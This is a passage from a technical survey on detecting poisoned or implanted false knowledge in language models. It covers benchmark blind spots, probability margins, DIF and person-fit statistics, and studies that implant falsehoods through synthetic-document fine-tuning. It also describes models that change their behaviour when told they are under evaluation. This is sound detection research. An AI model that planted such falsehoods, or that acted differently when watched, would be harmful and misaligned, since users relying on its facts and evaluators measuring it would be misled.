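Preferring questions with high discrimination helps to exclude those with a wrong answer key, which tend to have low discrimination. Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.75 mislabelled questions in random sets of 100 MMLU questions, against 0.01 in sets that their method chose. However, a widespread falsehood can affect the data in a similar way to a wrong key. If many of the 102 models had learned the same false claim from the same web text, strong models would fail a correctly marked question about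 it, and the method would tend to avoid that question.

Adaptive testing is still a reasonable way to rank models. Because it reduces a benchmark to 50 questions, it also leaves time for a separate, fixed set of questions about basic facts. But the 50 questions don't replace everything in the original benchmark.

### Questions on the right topic that miss the change

A multiple-choice question tests only how a model ranks the options offered, so it can miss a false answer that isn't among them. Suppose a model has learned that the capital of Spain is Beijing, and a question offers Madrid, Lisbon, Rome and Paris. If the model gives Beijing a probability of 0.7, Madrid 0.2 and the other three cities 0.1 between them, it will choose Madrid and be marked correct. A false drug dose can easily go undetected in the same way. If a planted dose is equally likely to be any of 20 plausible wrong values,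 and the test writer picked three of those 20 as wrong options, the planted dose will be among them only 15% of the time.

Whether a corrupted fact shows up also depends on the form of the question. Tian and Rizoiu removed the true capitals of 11 countries from the training text, added 800 false statements about each and trained the model only on the answers. A model with 1.5 billion parameters then gave the false capital in response to all 55 open prompts, including 11 that supplied the correct answer. Yet it got nine of 11 multiple-choice questions right, rejected all 11 false statements when asked to judge them, and named the right country in ten of 11 cases when given the city. Judged by multiple-choice questions alone, the model would have appeared to know the capitals well. Churina and colleagues found the opposite problem, in which a small model fails a multiple-choice question before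 anyone has corrupted the model.

*Layer of Truth* tests each fact with questions in ten formats. One fact is that the rubber object hockey players hit is a puck, and the planted answer is a ball. The table summarises a model's answers before poisoning and at the first checkpoint where the answer had flipped.

| Format | Before poisoning | After the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Puck | Ball |
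| Reworded question | Puck | Ball |
| One short sentence | Puck | Ball |
| True or false: it is a ball | False | Ball |
| Yes or no: it is a puck | No | Ball |
| Sentence to complete | Puck | A hard rubber disc |
| Question beginning "As of today" | Puck | A hard disc |
| One word only | Puck, in a full sentence | A hard rubber disc |
| Multiple choice | Hockey stick | Disc |
| Structured data (JSON) | 42 | No answer |

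The planted word appeared in five of the ten formats. Three of the other answers describe a puck quite accurately, so a lenient marker might accept them. The multiple-choice question offered puck, ball, disc and shuttlecock, and the model answered it wrongly both before and after poisoning. Its first answer was not one of the options. The question's sensitivity index is therefore zero, although the model's answer to the direct question had changed completely. The researchers write that the model answered "puck" across formats before poisoning, but three of those ten answers were wrong.

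The language of the question also matters. Churina and colleagues trained their models on false claims in English, then asked about those claims in English and Russian. Correct answers became rarer in both languages, but the English answers increasingly matched the planted falsehood, while the Russian ones were more often unclear. A tester who counted only exact repetitions of the falsehood would find less corruption in Russian.

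Even with open questions, wording and scoring can decide the result. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Llama model on false capitals for 12 countries and asked it to name each capital. When they accepted only the city's name as an answer, they found one false capital. When they also accepted complete statements that named the city as the capital, they found six in the same answers. When they asked for one factual sentence instead, the model gave 11. A Gemma model with the same training gave 11 or 12 under all three methods, so the strictest method would have made Llama seem almost unaffected by comparison.

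But asking for a full sentence does not always reveal the corruption. When the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 12 false facts, it named the false city 11 times out of 12 but gave the true capital in all 12 descriptive sentences. Each of these comparisons used one training run per model, which is too few to establish which wording is best, but the results show that a correct answer to one wording is not enough to conclude that a fact is intact.

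### What pass-or-fail scoring hides

To measure how strongly a model prefers the truth, researchers compare the probabilities that it assigns to a true answer $y^{+}$ and a false one $y^{-}$ after the same question $x$. The usual measure is a difference of logarithms,

$$m = \log p(y^{+}\mid x) - \log p(y^{-}\mid x).$$

A positive margin means the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and each nat multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 2.72. *Layer of Truth* uses this sum over the whole answer. Since longer answers usually have lower probabilities, Tian and Rizoiu average over the tokens in each answer and report the margin in nats per token.

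Researchers trained a small Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, on 500 false statements about each of 11 capitals. They ran the experiment three times, using different false capitals each time. The poisoned model still favoured the true capital in 15 of the 33 cases, so those facts survived on pass-or-fail scoring. But their average margin over the false answer fell from 18.4 nats per token to 0.15. For each token, a margin of 18.4 nats makes the true answer about 98 million times as probable as the false one, while a margin of 0.15 makes it only 1.16 times as probable.

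In the 18 cases that failed, the margin went from 16.4 nats in favour of the truth to 0.30 nats in favour of the falsehood. The margin therefore shifted slightly more, on average, for the facts that passed, but they passed because they had started with a larger margin.

Another of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments used a much lower dose, with 999 false statements spread over all the countries. Neither model wrote a false capital in answer to any of 55 prompts. But the probability of starting with the false answer was 12.8% in the smaller model, compared with 0.7% after clean training, and 13.5% in the larger one, compared with 0.005%. If each answer has a 12.8% chance of starting with the falsehood, a tester who samples 20 answers has about a 94% chance of seeing at least one that does. The clean and poisoned models differed in their training texts and amount of training, so some of the difference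 may have another cause.

Margins can also reveal past corruption after a developer has repaired the answers. After Tian and Rizoiu retrained poisoned models on the true capitals, those models and clean models given the same retraining both favoured the truth in 98.8% of comparisons. But the median margins were about 4.5 to 5.1 for the previously poisoned models and 12.9 to 16.8 for the clean ones. A weakened margin may also affect how a model uses a fact, which cannot be determined by asking for the fact directly.

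A model that never learned a fact well will also have a small margin, so a small margin doesn't prove corruption. The figure of 0.15 is suspicious only when compared with the 18.4. A positive margin doesn't guarantee a true answer either. Of the 17 false capitals that Tian and Rizoiu's Llama model asserted, ten were in answers to questions where the true capital had the higher score. They found no case in which a model stated the true capital while the false one scored higher. Computing the margin also requires guessing the falsehood, but a tester without a guess can still track the probability of the true answer.

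In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) replace the usual 0 or 1 in item response theory with the probability that a model gives the correct option. In their simulations, adding models with known probabilities improved the estimates of each question's difficulty and discrimination more efficiently than adding models with only right-or-wrong results. That advantage depends partly on their assumption that probabilities are less noisy. Their method still estimates general ability, but a tester could use the same probabilities to calculate $D_j$ for a single pair of models, even if no answer flips.

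Token probabilities are often unavailable. Takayama and Shimizu note that some companies do not disclose them, and that a model which reasons before answering has no simple next-token probability for its final choice. For such a model, the closest substitute is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. This can reveal a false answer that has a probability of 13%, but it is poor at detecting a fall in probability from near certainty to 99.9%.

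### Sudden flips during training

*Layer of Truth*, by Churina and colleagues, reports that the share of facts on which a model preferred the falsehood changed little for long stretches, with rapid rises in between. When all of the training text was false, a visible shift came after about 1,000 of roughly 12,000 steps. The researchers suggest that false associations stay latent until exposure reaches a critical level and then quickly become dominant.

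Part of the suddenness may come from pass-or-fail scoring, which changes only when the model switches from preferring the true answer to preferring the false one, even if its preference has been shifting steadily. In Tian and Rizoiu's work, doubling the false statements from 500 to 1,000 per capital raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average preference for the false answer from 0.43 to 0.57, on a scale where 0.5 is an even balance. The share of direct questions on which the model preferred the false answer rose from 54.5% to 100%.

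Churina and colleagues' measurements inside the three-billion-parameter model suggest both fast and gradual change. They took the difference between the model's raw scores for the first token of the true and false answers, averaged over the 52 facts. With entirely false text, the difference fell quickly, from about +0.5 at step 100 to −4.8 at step 1,161, and then only to −7.3 over the remaining 10,000 or so steps. With half the text false, the decline looks more gradual, reaching only −0.6 by step 5,825 and −1.5 by the end.

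If preferences decline gradually, a developer who tests a model during an update can see the decline in the margins while every answer is still correct. But if preferences collapse within a few hundred steps, a test just before the collapse shows no warning on any score, and the developer will find the change only by testing again afterwards.

Averaging can hide corrupted facts in either case. When 10% of the training text was false, the model gave the planted answer 8% of the time, even though its average margin stayed between +3 and +4 in the final layers, which suggests intact knowledge. The many facts the model still held firmly outweighed the few that had flipped, so margins have to be checked one fact at a time.

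## Testing whether particular questions behave differently for a suspect model

Exam companies routinely look for unfair questions by checking whether a question is harder for one group of people than for equally able people in another. The same check could in principle expose a corrupted fact, because a model that has learned the wrong position for the spleen should do worse on questions about the spleen than other models that know as much anatomy.

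### A difference at equal ability

Differential item functioning, or DIF, is a difference between groups in the chance of answering an item correctly, at equal overall ability. Let $\theta$ stand for ability and let $X_j = 1$ mean a correct answer to item $j$. The item has no DIF between clean and suspect models if

$$P(X_j = 1 \mid \theta, \text{clean}) = P(X_j = 1 \mid \theta, \text{suspect}) \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

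A difference in results between clean and suspect models is not enough to show that a question has differential item functioning (DIF). *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) calls such a difference impact. Suppose that capable models, clean or suspect, have a 90% chance of answering a question correctly, and weak models have a 50% chance. If 80 of 100 clean models are capable but only 20 of 100 suspect ones are, the clean group gets the question right 82% of the time and the suspect group 58%. The 24-point gap arises only because the suspect group contains more weak models. If the suspect models are instead stronger on average, their general advantage can cancel out a loss on one question, so the two groups get the same result even though the question has DIF.

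DIF is uniform if a group's disadvantage, usually measured in odds, is the same at every level of ability. It is non-uniform if the size or direction of the disadvantage changes with ability. Corruption could cause either kind. A false dose repeated in thousands of documents might affect all models about equally. If it appears in only a few, perhaps only the larger models would learn it, and the disadvantage would then be concentrated among the most capable models.

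### The Mantel-Haenszel method

In *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, Holland and Thayer (1986) took a method for measuring one association across several two-by-two tables and applied it to exam questions. The tester sorts test-takers into strata by total score, counts right and wrong answers in each, and combines the results.

Suppose a tester has 100 clean models and 100 suspect ones and asks them all for the maximum dose of a drug. In each group, half the models scored low on the rest of the benchmark and half scored high.

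| Stratum | Clean, right | Clean, wrong | Suspect, right | Suspect, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower scores | 30 | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Higher scores | 45 | 5 | 30 | 20 |

Call the four counts in stratum $s$, from left to right, $A_s$, $B_s$, $C_s$ and $D_s$, and their total $N_s$. The common odds ratio is

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_s A_s D_s / N_s}{\sum_s B_s C_s / N_s} = \frac{10.5 + 9}{3 + 1.5} = 4.33.$$

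So among models with similar total scores, the odds of a correct answer are 4.33 times as high for a clean model as for a suspect one. The American testing organisation ETS converts this ratio to what it calls the delta scale:

$$-2.35 \ln \hat\alpha = -3.45.$$

The negative sign means the question is harder for the group under investigation. The natural logarithm of the odds ratio is 1.47, which expresses the same difference in logits. According to *Mantel-Haenszel DIF and PROX are Equivalent!*, ETS's top category requires the DIF to be at least 0.64 logits and significantly greater than 0.43 logits. With a standard error of 0.33 logits, the dose question easily meets both conditions.

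ETS uses a second method, standardization, to describe DIF in more familiar units. It finds the gap in the share of correct answers within each stratum, then averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of suspect models in that stratum. Here the gap is 30 percentage points in both strata, so the average is also 30.

To check whether chance could explain the result, the tester adds up the clean models' correct answers and compares the total with the number expected if the two groups were equally likely to be right within each stratum. The clean models gave 75 correct answers, against an expected 60, and the variance is 10.98. The test statistic is

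$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|75 - 60| - 0.5)^2}{10.98} = 19.1,$$

which would occur by chance about once in 80,000 times.

That is strong evidence if the tester planned from the start to check the dose question. A tester who checks all 1,273 questions in MedQA at the usual 5% level should expect about 64 false alarms. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* warns, based on simulations, that when the method flags only about 5% of the questions on a school exam, a sizeable proportion of the flags may be false. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of questions. The dose question would then still be flagged on a benchmark the size of MedQA, but not on one the size of MMLU.

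Small groups are a bigger problem. With 20 models in each group and the same proportions, a difference this large would occur by chance about 10% of the time. *DIF detection* reports that the Mantel-Haenszel method found differences between men and women in groups of 1,000 but missed them when researchers randomly cut the groups to 100.

Because the method averages over strata, it can also miss non-uniform DIF, since a loss among strong models may cancel a gain among weak ones. Logistic regression avoids this by modelling the two effects separately:

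$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 S + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 S G,$$

where $S$ is the total score and $G$ is 1 for a suspect model and 0 for a clean one. If $\beta_3$ is zero, $\beta_2$ measures uniform DIF. A non-zero $\beta_3$ means that the disadvantage changes with the score. In the example, the odds ratio is 3.5 in the lower stratum and 6 in the higher one. With $S$ set to 0 and 1 for the two strata, $\beta_3$ is −0.54 with a standard error of 0.70, so there is no good evidence that the DIF is non-uniform.

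A third approach uses the item response curves that adaptive benchmarks rely on. The tester estimates a question's curve separately for each group and compares the curves. The question has uniform DIF if the curves differ only in difficulty, and non-uniform DIF if they differ in discrimination.

### What to match on

All of these methods need a measure of ability, and the obvious one is the score on the same test. This looks circular, because it uses possibly faulty questions to find faulty ones. ETS acknowledges the concern but considers test scores almost always the best measure available. To reduce the problem, its analysts run a preliminary DIF analysis, remove the questions with high DIF values from the matching score, and match the test-takers again. Psychometricians call this purification and sometimes repeat it for several rounds.

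If only one answer in 1,273 is corrupted, purification hardly matters, because the corruption lowers the total score by less than a tenth of a percentage point. It matters more on a short test. Suppose a model has learned falsehoods that affect five of 20 questions about drugs. Its total could fall by a quarter, and the tester would then compare it with models that know less about drugs. The loss on the five corrupted questions would look smaller than it is, and the model would look suspiciously good on the other 15. Removing the five from the total would correct this, if the first round identified them. If corruption affected most of the 20 questions, the first round might remove the uncorrupted ones instead.

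Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013), in *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures*, used simulations to test the common assumption that purification always makes DIF results more accurate. They found that it sometimes does not.

Another option is to use anchor items, which are questions that the tester assumes are unaffected and uses to put the two groups on the same scale. A tester who suspects that a model has learned false drug doses could use anatomy questions as anchors. But the model may know less about drugs than about anatomy, and many drug questions would then show DIF even without corruption.

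Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used anchors to find out which questions become harder or easier in translation. They gave a set of school mathematics problems in 11 languages to 102 models and a multilingual version of MMLU in seven languages to 103. For each language, the anchors were the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. If $b_j$ is a question's difficulty and $A$ is the set of anchors, the shift for language $L$ relative to English is, in essence,

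$$\Delta b_j = \left(b_j^{L} - b_j^{\text{English}}\right) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A}\left(b_i^{L} - b_i^{\text{English}}\right).$$

The second term removes the general effect of a language being harder for the models. Even so, on average 48.3% of the mathematics problems and 31.8% of the MMLU questions tested shifted significantly. The mean shifts were 1.14 and 1.50 logits respectively, about twice the threshold for ETS's top category. In Swahili, 69% of the MMLU questions shifted.

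Nobody had planted anything in these models, and the same models answered in every language, so a tester who compared a suspect model's answers in Swahili with reference results in English would flag most of the benchmark. Dhar and colleagues tested only for shifts in difficulty. Discrimination varied so much between languages that they found no stable anchors for it. Rankings of the mathematics problems in different languages agreed at 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination, where 1 is perfect agreement. All of the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so larger ones may be more consistent.

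### DIF between ordinary models

A question can also behave differently for two families of models in the same language. Zheng and Yang measured this for Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi models on MMLU, MMLU-Pro, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They first estimated what each model should get right from its general pattern of answers, without using the family labels. For question $i$ and a model $m$ from family $f$, the log-odds of a correct answer are

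$$\eta_{im} + b_i + \delta_{if},$$

where $\eta_{im}$ is the contribution of the model's abilities, $b_i$ is how easy the question is, and $\delta_{if}$ is what remains for the family. The difference between the largest and smallest $\delta_{if}$ is the question's DIF. They purified the ability estimate in three rounds before choosing the low-DIF half of the questions on which they rescored the models.

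The overall rankings of models hardly changed, with only 2.5 to 4.2% of all pairs from different families swapping places. But among pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other, 30.9 to 47.1% swapped on the four benchmarks other than WinoGrande, which was 16.9 to 28.6 percentage points more than with randomly chosen questions.

These figures depend partly on the method of adjusting for ability, and a different method reduced the excess to between 7.5 and 23.1 points. Some of the effect is also unrelated to family, since close pairs from the same family swapped about ten points more often than they did with random questions.

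Differential item functioning (DIF) was partly reproducible. Zheng and Yang split the models into two halves by uploader. Between 31.5% and 38.5% of the questions in the top fifth for DIF in one half were also in the top fifth in the other, compared with 20% expected by chance. They had two language models label 250 high-DIF questions and 250 matched controls for features such as whether the question involved space or time. No feature reliably distinguished the two sets, and no model family had an advantage across all the benchmarks.

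A falsehood that one developer's models had all learned from the same web pages would appear in $\delta_{if}$, but so would the effects of architecture, training data and choices by the people who uploaded the models. The study does not show how much of the DIF, if any, comes from false beliefs. The ability adjustment could even hide some false beliefs, because for MMLU it used 128 dimensions, which is probably enough to treat a set of mistakes shared by many models as a difference in ability.

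Some DIF has a more ordinary cause. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 BBH questions. They placed each model and each question as a point on a map, and added the distance between them to the item response model. The closer a model is to a question, the better it does on that question relative to its overall performance. Questions with the same correct answer often clustered together.

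One task asks whether a person in a short puzzle is telling the truth. The model BgGPT got all 122 questions right when the answer was "Yes" and all 128 wrong when it was "No". Hebrew-Gemma got every "No" right and every "Yes" wrong. The simplest explanation is that BgGPT always answered "Yes" and Hebrew-Gemma always answered "No", although the data show only whether each answer was correct. Someone who tested BgGPT only with questions whose true answer is "No", such as "Is the spleen on the right side of the body?", might conclude that it had learned a falsehood. Tests for corruption should therefore include some questions whose true answer is "Yes" and some whose true answer is "No".

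Answer preferences also affected the rankings. A Phi model and a DeepSeek model differed by only 14 correct answers, but on 2,158 questions one was right and the other was wrong. When Luo, Jiang and colleagues removed the estimated effect of answer preferences from the scores, Phi fell from 396th to 814th place and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th.

### From exam candidates to models

No published study appears to use DIF to detect corrupted knowledge in a language model. Zheng and Yang's survey of related work lists research on questions that favour humans or chatbots, on scoring rules that give less weight to questions with DIF, and on differences between Llama and Qwen models. None of it concerns planted or accidental falsehoods.

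The idea is still attractive because corrupted knowledge fits the definition of DIF well, in that the model does worse on a few questions while its overall ability stays about the same. In the corruption experiments, further training lowered the scores of both clean and poisoned models, and comparing models with similar total scores avoids mistaking that general decline for corrupted knowledge. The test may still flag questions that ordinary fine-tuning makes harder, so the clean group should consist of models fine-tuned similarly to the suspect model.

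DIF compares groups, but a tester often has only one suspect model. Suppose the suspect reliably gets a question wrong that all 50 clean models of similar ability get right. If the suspect were no different from the others, the chance that it would be the one to fail is 1 in 51, or about 2%. This is mildly suspicious if the tester chose the question in advance. To reach the corrected threshold for all 1,273 MedQA questions, the tester would need about 25,000 clean models of similar ability. Takayama and Shimizu point out that repeated queries to one model reduce noise but don't add independent test-takers, so asking the suspect the same question many times doesn't reduce the number of clean models needed.

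A tester who has a clean twin of the suspect model can compare the two question by question, but this is not a test of differential item functioning (DIF). *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) uses McNemar-type tests to find items that models are more likely to leave without a valid answer in Chinese than in English, or the reverse. It does not treat the results as conventional DIF, because the comparison does not adjust for an underlying trait.

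Groups of suspect models do exist. Hundreds of people may have fine-tuned models on the same doubtful data set, or a tester may want to compare models trained before and after a rumour spread online. But these models are often related, and 50 descendants of one poisoned base model are closer to one case than to 50. If the answers of any two models in a group have a correlation of $\rho$ beyond what their abilities explain, $n$ of them provide about as much information as

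$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent models. With 50 models and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. The Mantel-Haenszel test assumes that all 50 are independent, so it would greatly overstate the evidence. It might correctly find that the descendants do worse on a question, but the cause could be any peculiarity of their common ancestor.

Small and irregular groups also make item response curves unreliable. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four estimation tools on benchmark results simulated under 18,000 sets of conditions, based on six real benchmarks. The classical tools could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable results for individual questions when there were few models or the models' abilities were not normally distributed. Both conditions are common in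 AI evaluation, and a DIF analysis needs good estimates for individual questions in each group.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) divided their models into random halves and estimated each question's discrimination in both. Among AdvBench's harmful prompts, the 25 that discriminated best in one half kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other. Statistical constraints that rule out extreme values raised this to 68%. Without those constraints, a tester could easily mistake an estimation error for non-uniform DIF.

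DIF also cannot find a falsehood that the benchmark does not cover, or one that does not change the model's answers, as happened with MMLU's two questions about the spleen's position.

Even a reliable difference between models may reflect ordinary specialisation. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 71 models on questions from 11 areas of medicine. Kimi-k2 came 12th overall but did better than GPT-5, the overall leader, on communication with patients, although that comparison used only 31 questions. Kimi-k2 was much weaker on the lungs and kidneys. A DIF analysis that matched models on their overall medical score would probably flag many kidney questions for Kimi-k2, although there is no reason to think that anyone had tampered with it. Matching on the kidney score instead would remove most of those flags, but it would leave fewer questions to match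 on and would hide any corruption that affected most of the kidney questions.

The choice of wrong answer can help distinguish corruption from a gap in knowledge, but standard DIF methods record only whether an answer was right. A model that does not know a dose should choose among the wrong options roughly at random, whereas models that have learned the same false dose should choose the same one. In the earlier example, the suspect models in the lower stratum gave 35 wrong answers. If the question has three wrong options, guessing would put about 12 answers on each, so ignorance would be a poor explanation if 30 of the 35 fell on one option. A popular misconception or an error in the answer key could still produce that pattern, so somebody would have to check the dose against a reliable source.

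### Person fit for a single model

Person fit measures how closely a test-taker's pattern of right and wrong answers matches the pattern expected for someone of that ability. It can test a single suspect model, although the tester still needs other models to estimate how hard the questions are. Exam companies use it to look for cheating, because a candidate who misses easy questions but gets hard ones right may have copied the hard answers. A model with a corrupted basic fact would likewise miss an easy question that a model of its ability should get right.

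The best-known measure is $l_z$. Let $P_j$ be the chance that a test-taker of this ability answers question $j$ correctly, and let $x_j$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The log-likelihood of the whole pattern is

$$l_0 = \sum_j \left[x_j \ln P_j + (1-x_j)\ln(1-P_j)\right],$$

and $l_z$ compares it with its expected value and variance:

$$l_z = \frac{l_0 - E(l_0)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(l_0)}}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(l_0) = \sum_j P_j(1-P_j)\left[\ln\frac{P_j}{1-P_j}\right]^2.$$

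A large negative $l_0$ means the pattern is unlikely. A wrong answer lowers $l_0$ by 2.94 compared with a right one when $P_j$ is 0.95, but by only 0.41 when $P_j$ is 0.6.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used $l_z$ to detect models that behave differently under evaluation. They worked with 196 harmful requests from HarmBench, where refusing counts as a correct answer. In some runs, a prompt told the model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every request, only to the type of harm on which the model was weakest, or only when a certain phrase appeared. They flagged a run if its $l_z$ was lower than that of 90% of 171 ordinary models. This threshold caught at least 80% of the runs in which the model had changed its behaviour selectively.

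The method largely missed models that were more cautious about everything, because they look like any other cautious model. Finding them required comparing a model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate. This limitation matters less for corrupted knowledge, which is selective by definition. But selective caution could affect a whole category of requests, while a false dose may affect a single question.

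A simple case shows the effect of a few odd answers. Suppose that half of a test's questions are easy for the model ($P_j = 0.95$) and half are hard ($P_j = 0.6$), and that corruption makes it always fail some of the easy ones. The table assumes that the model's ability is known, $l_z$ follows a normal distribution, and the tester accepts a 10% false-alarm rate.

| Questions in the test | Average fall in $l_z$ from one corrupted answer | Chance of flagging a model with one | Corrupted answers needed for an 80% chance |
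|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.59 | 24% | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 14% | 12 |
| 14,042 | 0.05 | 11% | 43 |

On a test the size of MMLU, $l_z$ is barely more likely to flag a model with one corrupted answer than a clean one. The corrupted answer shifts $l_z$ by a little over twice as many standard errors as it shifts the total score, but ordinary variation on the other questions still hides it.

The tester has to estimate a model's ability from the same answers used to compute $l_z$. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) explains that this makes the standard normal distribution only an approximation for $l_z$, although many users have assumed that $l_z$ follows it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoided this assumption by taking the threshold from real models.

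A 10% false-alarm rate is also high if corruption is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models are corrupted and the test catches 80% of them, which is optimistic for a narrow falsehood. It would flag eight corrupted models and 99 clean ones, so only about one in 13 flagged models would be corrupted.

Ordinary models can also do worse on easier questions. In the medical study by Luo, Wu and colleagues, codex-mini, one of the stronger models, answered 98.1% of the easy questions correctly but only 88.5% of the extremely easy ones. The researchers suggest that such models respond more to a question's familiar form than to its difficulty, but they leave the cause open. A tester looking for corrupted basic facts would first have to rule out that kind of explanation.

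Person fit is much more useful on a small set of questions about one claim. Suppose a model fails 12 easy questions about the spleen's position, each with a $P_j$ of 0.95. In a test of 14,042 questions, those failures would lower $l_z$ by about 0.6 and raise the chance of a flag from 10% to 25%. Scored on their own, they give an $l_z$ of about −15. This overstates the evidence, because the formula treats the answers as independent, and a model that doesn't know where the spleen is could fail several of them together. A tester can avoid the formula by giving the same 12 questions to clean models and counting how many fail all 12. The tester has to choose the questions before seeing the suspect's answers, because searching a large benchmark would turn up an odd-looking cluster of mistakes in almost any model.

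## When a model answers correctly and still acts on the falsehood

A short list of direct questions can find a falsehood that a benchmark misses, but only if the model repeats the falsehood when asked. Tian and Rizoiu trained a small Qwen model on statements that Berlin is the capital of Chile. The model correctly answered the Chilean peso when they asked for the currency of Chile's capital, but when they told it to name the capital first, it wrote "Berlin" and gave the currency as the euro.

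The model can answer the first question from what it knows about Chile, without recalling the capital. Naming the capital brings the false fact into the answer, and the rest of the answer follows from it. Across 231 questions of this kind, three poisoned models gave answers that fitted the false city 63 times when they named the capital first and once when they did not. Models trained on the true capitals never gave such an answer. The experiment shows that this can happen but not how often, because only four prompts passed the strictest checks, which required, among other things, that the clean model answer correctly in both formats.

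### What a direct question can establish

Corrupted knowledge includes false claims that a model states or acts on. A direct probe, which is a question about a fact suspected of being corrupted, tests only what the model states.

A model can answer a direct question falsely without holding a false belief, meaning a stable disposition to assert a claim and act on it. It may have guessed, it may answer "No" to everything, or training may have changed its reply to one form of question and little else. A correct answer doesn't rule out a false belief either, because a model can name a country's true capital and still make choices that fit the false one. To find out whether a fact is intact, a tester has to give the model tasks that depend on it.

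### Measuring belief depth

Slocum and colleagues measure belief depth in three ways. The first, which they call generality, is whether the model uses a claim in tasks that never mention it. To test this with the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F, they asked for smart oven code, safety protocols for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The estimate depends on the claim only indirectly, because hotter ovens wear out faster.

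The second measure is robustness. The researchers told a model that its training had included a false claim and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns.

The third concerns internal representations. The researchers train a simple classifier on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to separate true statements from false ones. They then check whether the classifier labels the implanted claim as true or false.

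Researchers compared three ways of implanting 24 false claims, mostly in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each claim came with a background story several paragraphs long. For prompting, they generated 20 persuasive prompts and kept the most effective. For model editing, they broke the story into single-sentence associations and changed the model's weights to match. For synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

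### How the three methods compared

Prompted and fine-tuned models both used most of the claims in related tasks, while edited models rarely did. One claim credited an invented researcher with discovering that traders unconsciously set prices by Fibonacci ratios. Asked whether a finance degree should include more psychology, the fine-tuned model recommended it and cited the invented research, while the edited model weighed both options without mentioning it. The comparison may be unfair to editing, which researchers developed for short associations such as the one between France and Paris, but making more edits per claim did not consistently help.

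When challenged, only the fine-tuned models kept repeating the implanted claims. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim that it had passed. After the warning about false training, the fine-tuned model repeated the false result, including the invented margin of 52% to 48%, while the prompted and edited models gave the true result.

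Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on six implanted claims, letting it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It switched between the implanted claim and the correct one partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one answer it described 350°F as the common advice for cakes, then chose 450°F.

Detailed evidence worked better than argument. When a simulated web search returned a full account of the truth, the fine-tuned models gave up many of their false claims. But a search that returned the false account moved the original model about as far on most types of claim. The models may defer to whatever a search returns, so this result is weak evidence of how deep the belief was.

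The classifier labeled most prompted and fine-tuned claims as true. In a stricter test on a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues trained classifiers to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements. These classifiers detected most of the falsehoods, but missed the fine-tuned claims about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The model may still believe a falsehood that a classifier detects, because the synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web text and the classifier may have detected that difference.

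Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used another method to look inside models, translating their activations into words. When an unmodified model processed a false claim, the translations tended to include words such as "false" and "mistaken". In a model fine-tuned on that claim, these words appeared much less often for it, but still appeared for other false claims. Sutradhar and Roger also warn that a measure of belief becomes less trustworthy once someone trains a model to do well on it, so a developer who used belief tests to steer training could not rely on the same tests to check the result.

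### Plausible falsehoods go deeper

Fine-tuning was least reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that bees can break the sound barrier. It worked much better for invented but conceivable events and for technical claims that sound right, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The best predictor of success was the probability the original model assigned to the false option in a two-way question, which accounted for about 60% of the variation across the 24 claims on most measures of belief.

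None of the claims was about a drug dose. The closest was a false account of a drug for the nerve disease ALS, in which an expert committee unanimously recommended approval after strong trial results. A dose that is wrong by a factor of two is more like that account than like a claim about a supersonic bee, so it could plausibly become a deep belief. A wildly wrong dose might be harder to implant.

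One of the implausible claims the researchers implanted was that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Gravity actually weakens with the square of distance, so doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force to a quarter. Under the false law, the force would fall to an eighth. The fine-tuned model used the false law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to critique a text that stated it.

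This model uses the false law when it calculates but spots the error when it looks for mistakes, so it would be artificial to insist that it either believes the law or does not. For someone relying on its calculations, its use of the law matters more, and a tester who only asked the model to check the text would miss it. Asking for a critique also hints that something is wrong. Such requests substantially reduced agreement with the most implausible claims but had less effect on plausible ones, so they work worst on the falsehoods that are easiest to implant.

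### A game that turns answers into decisions

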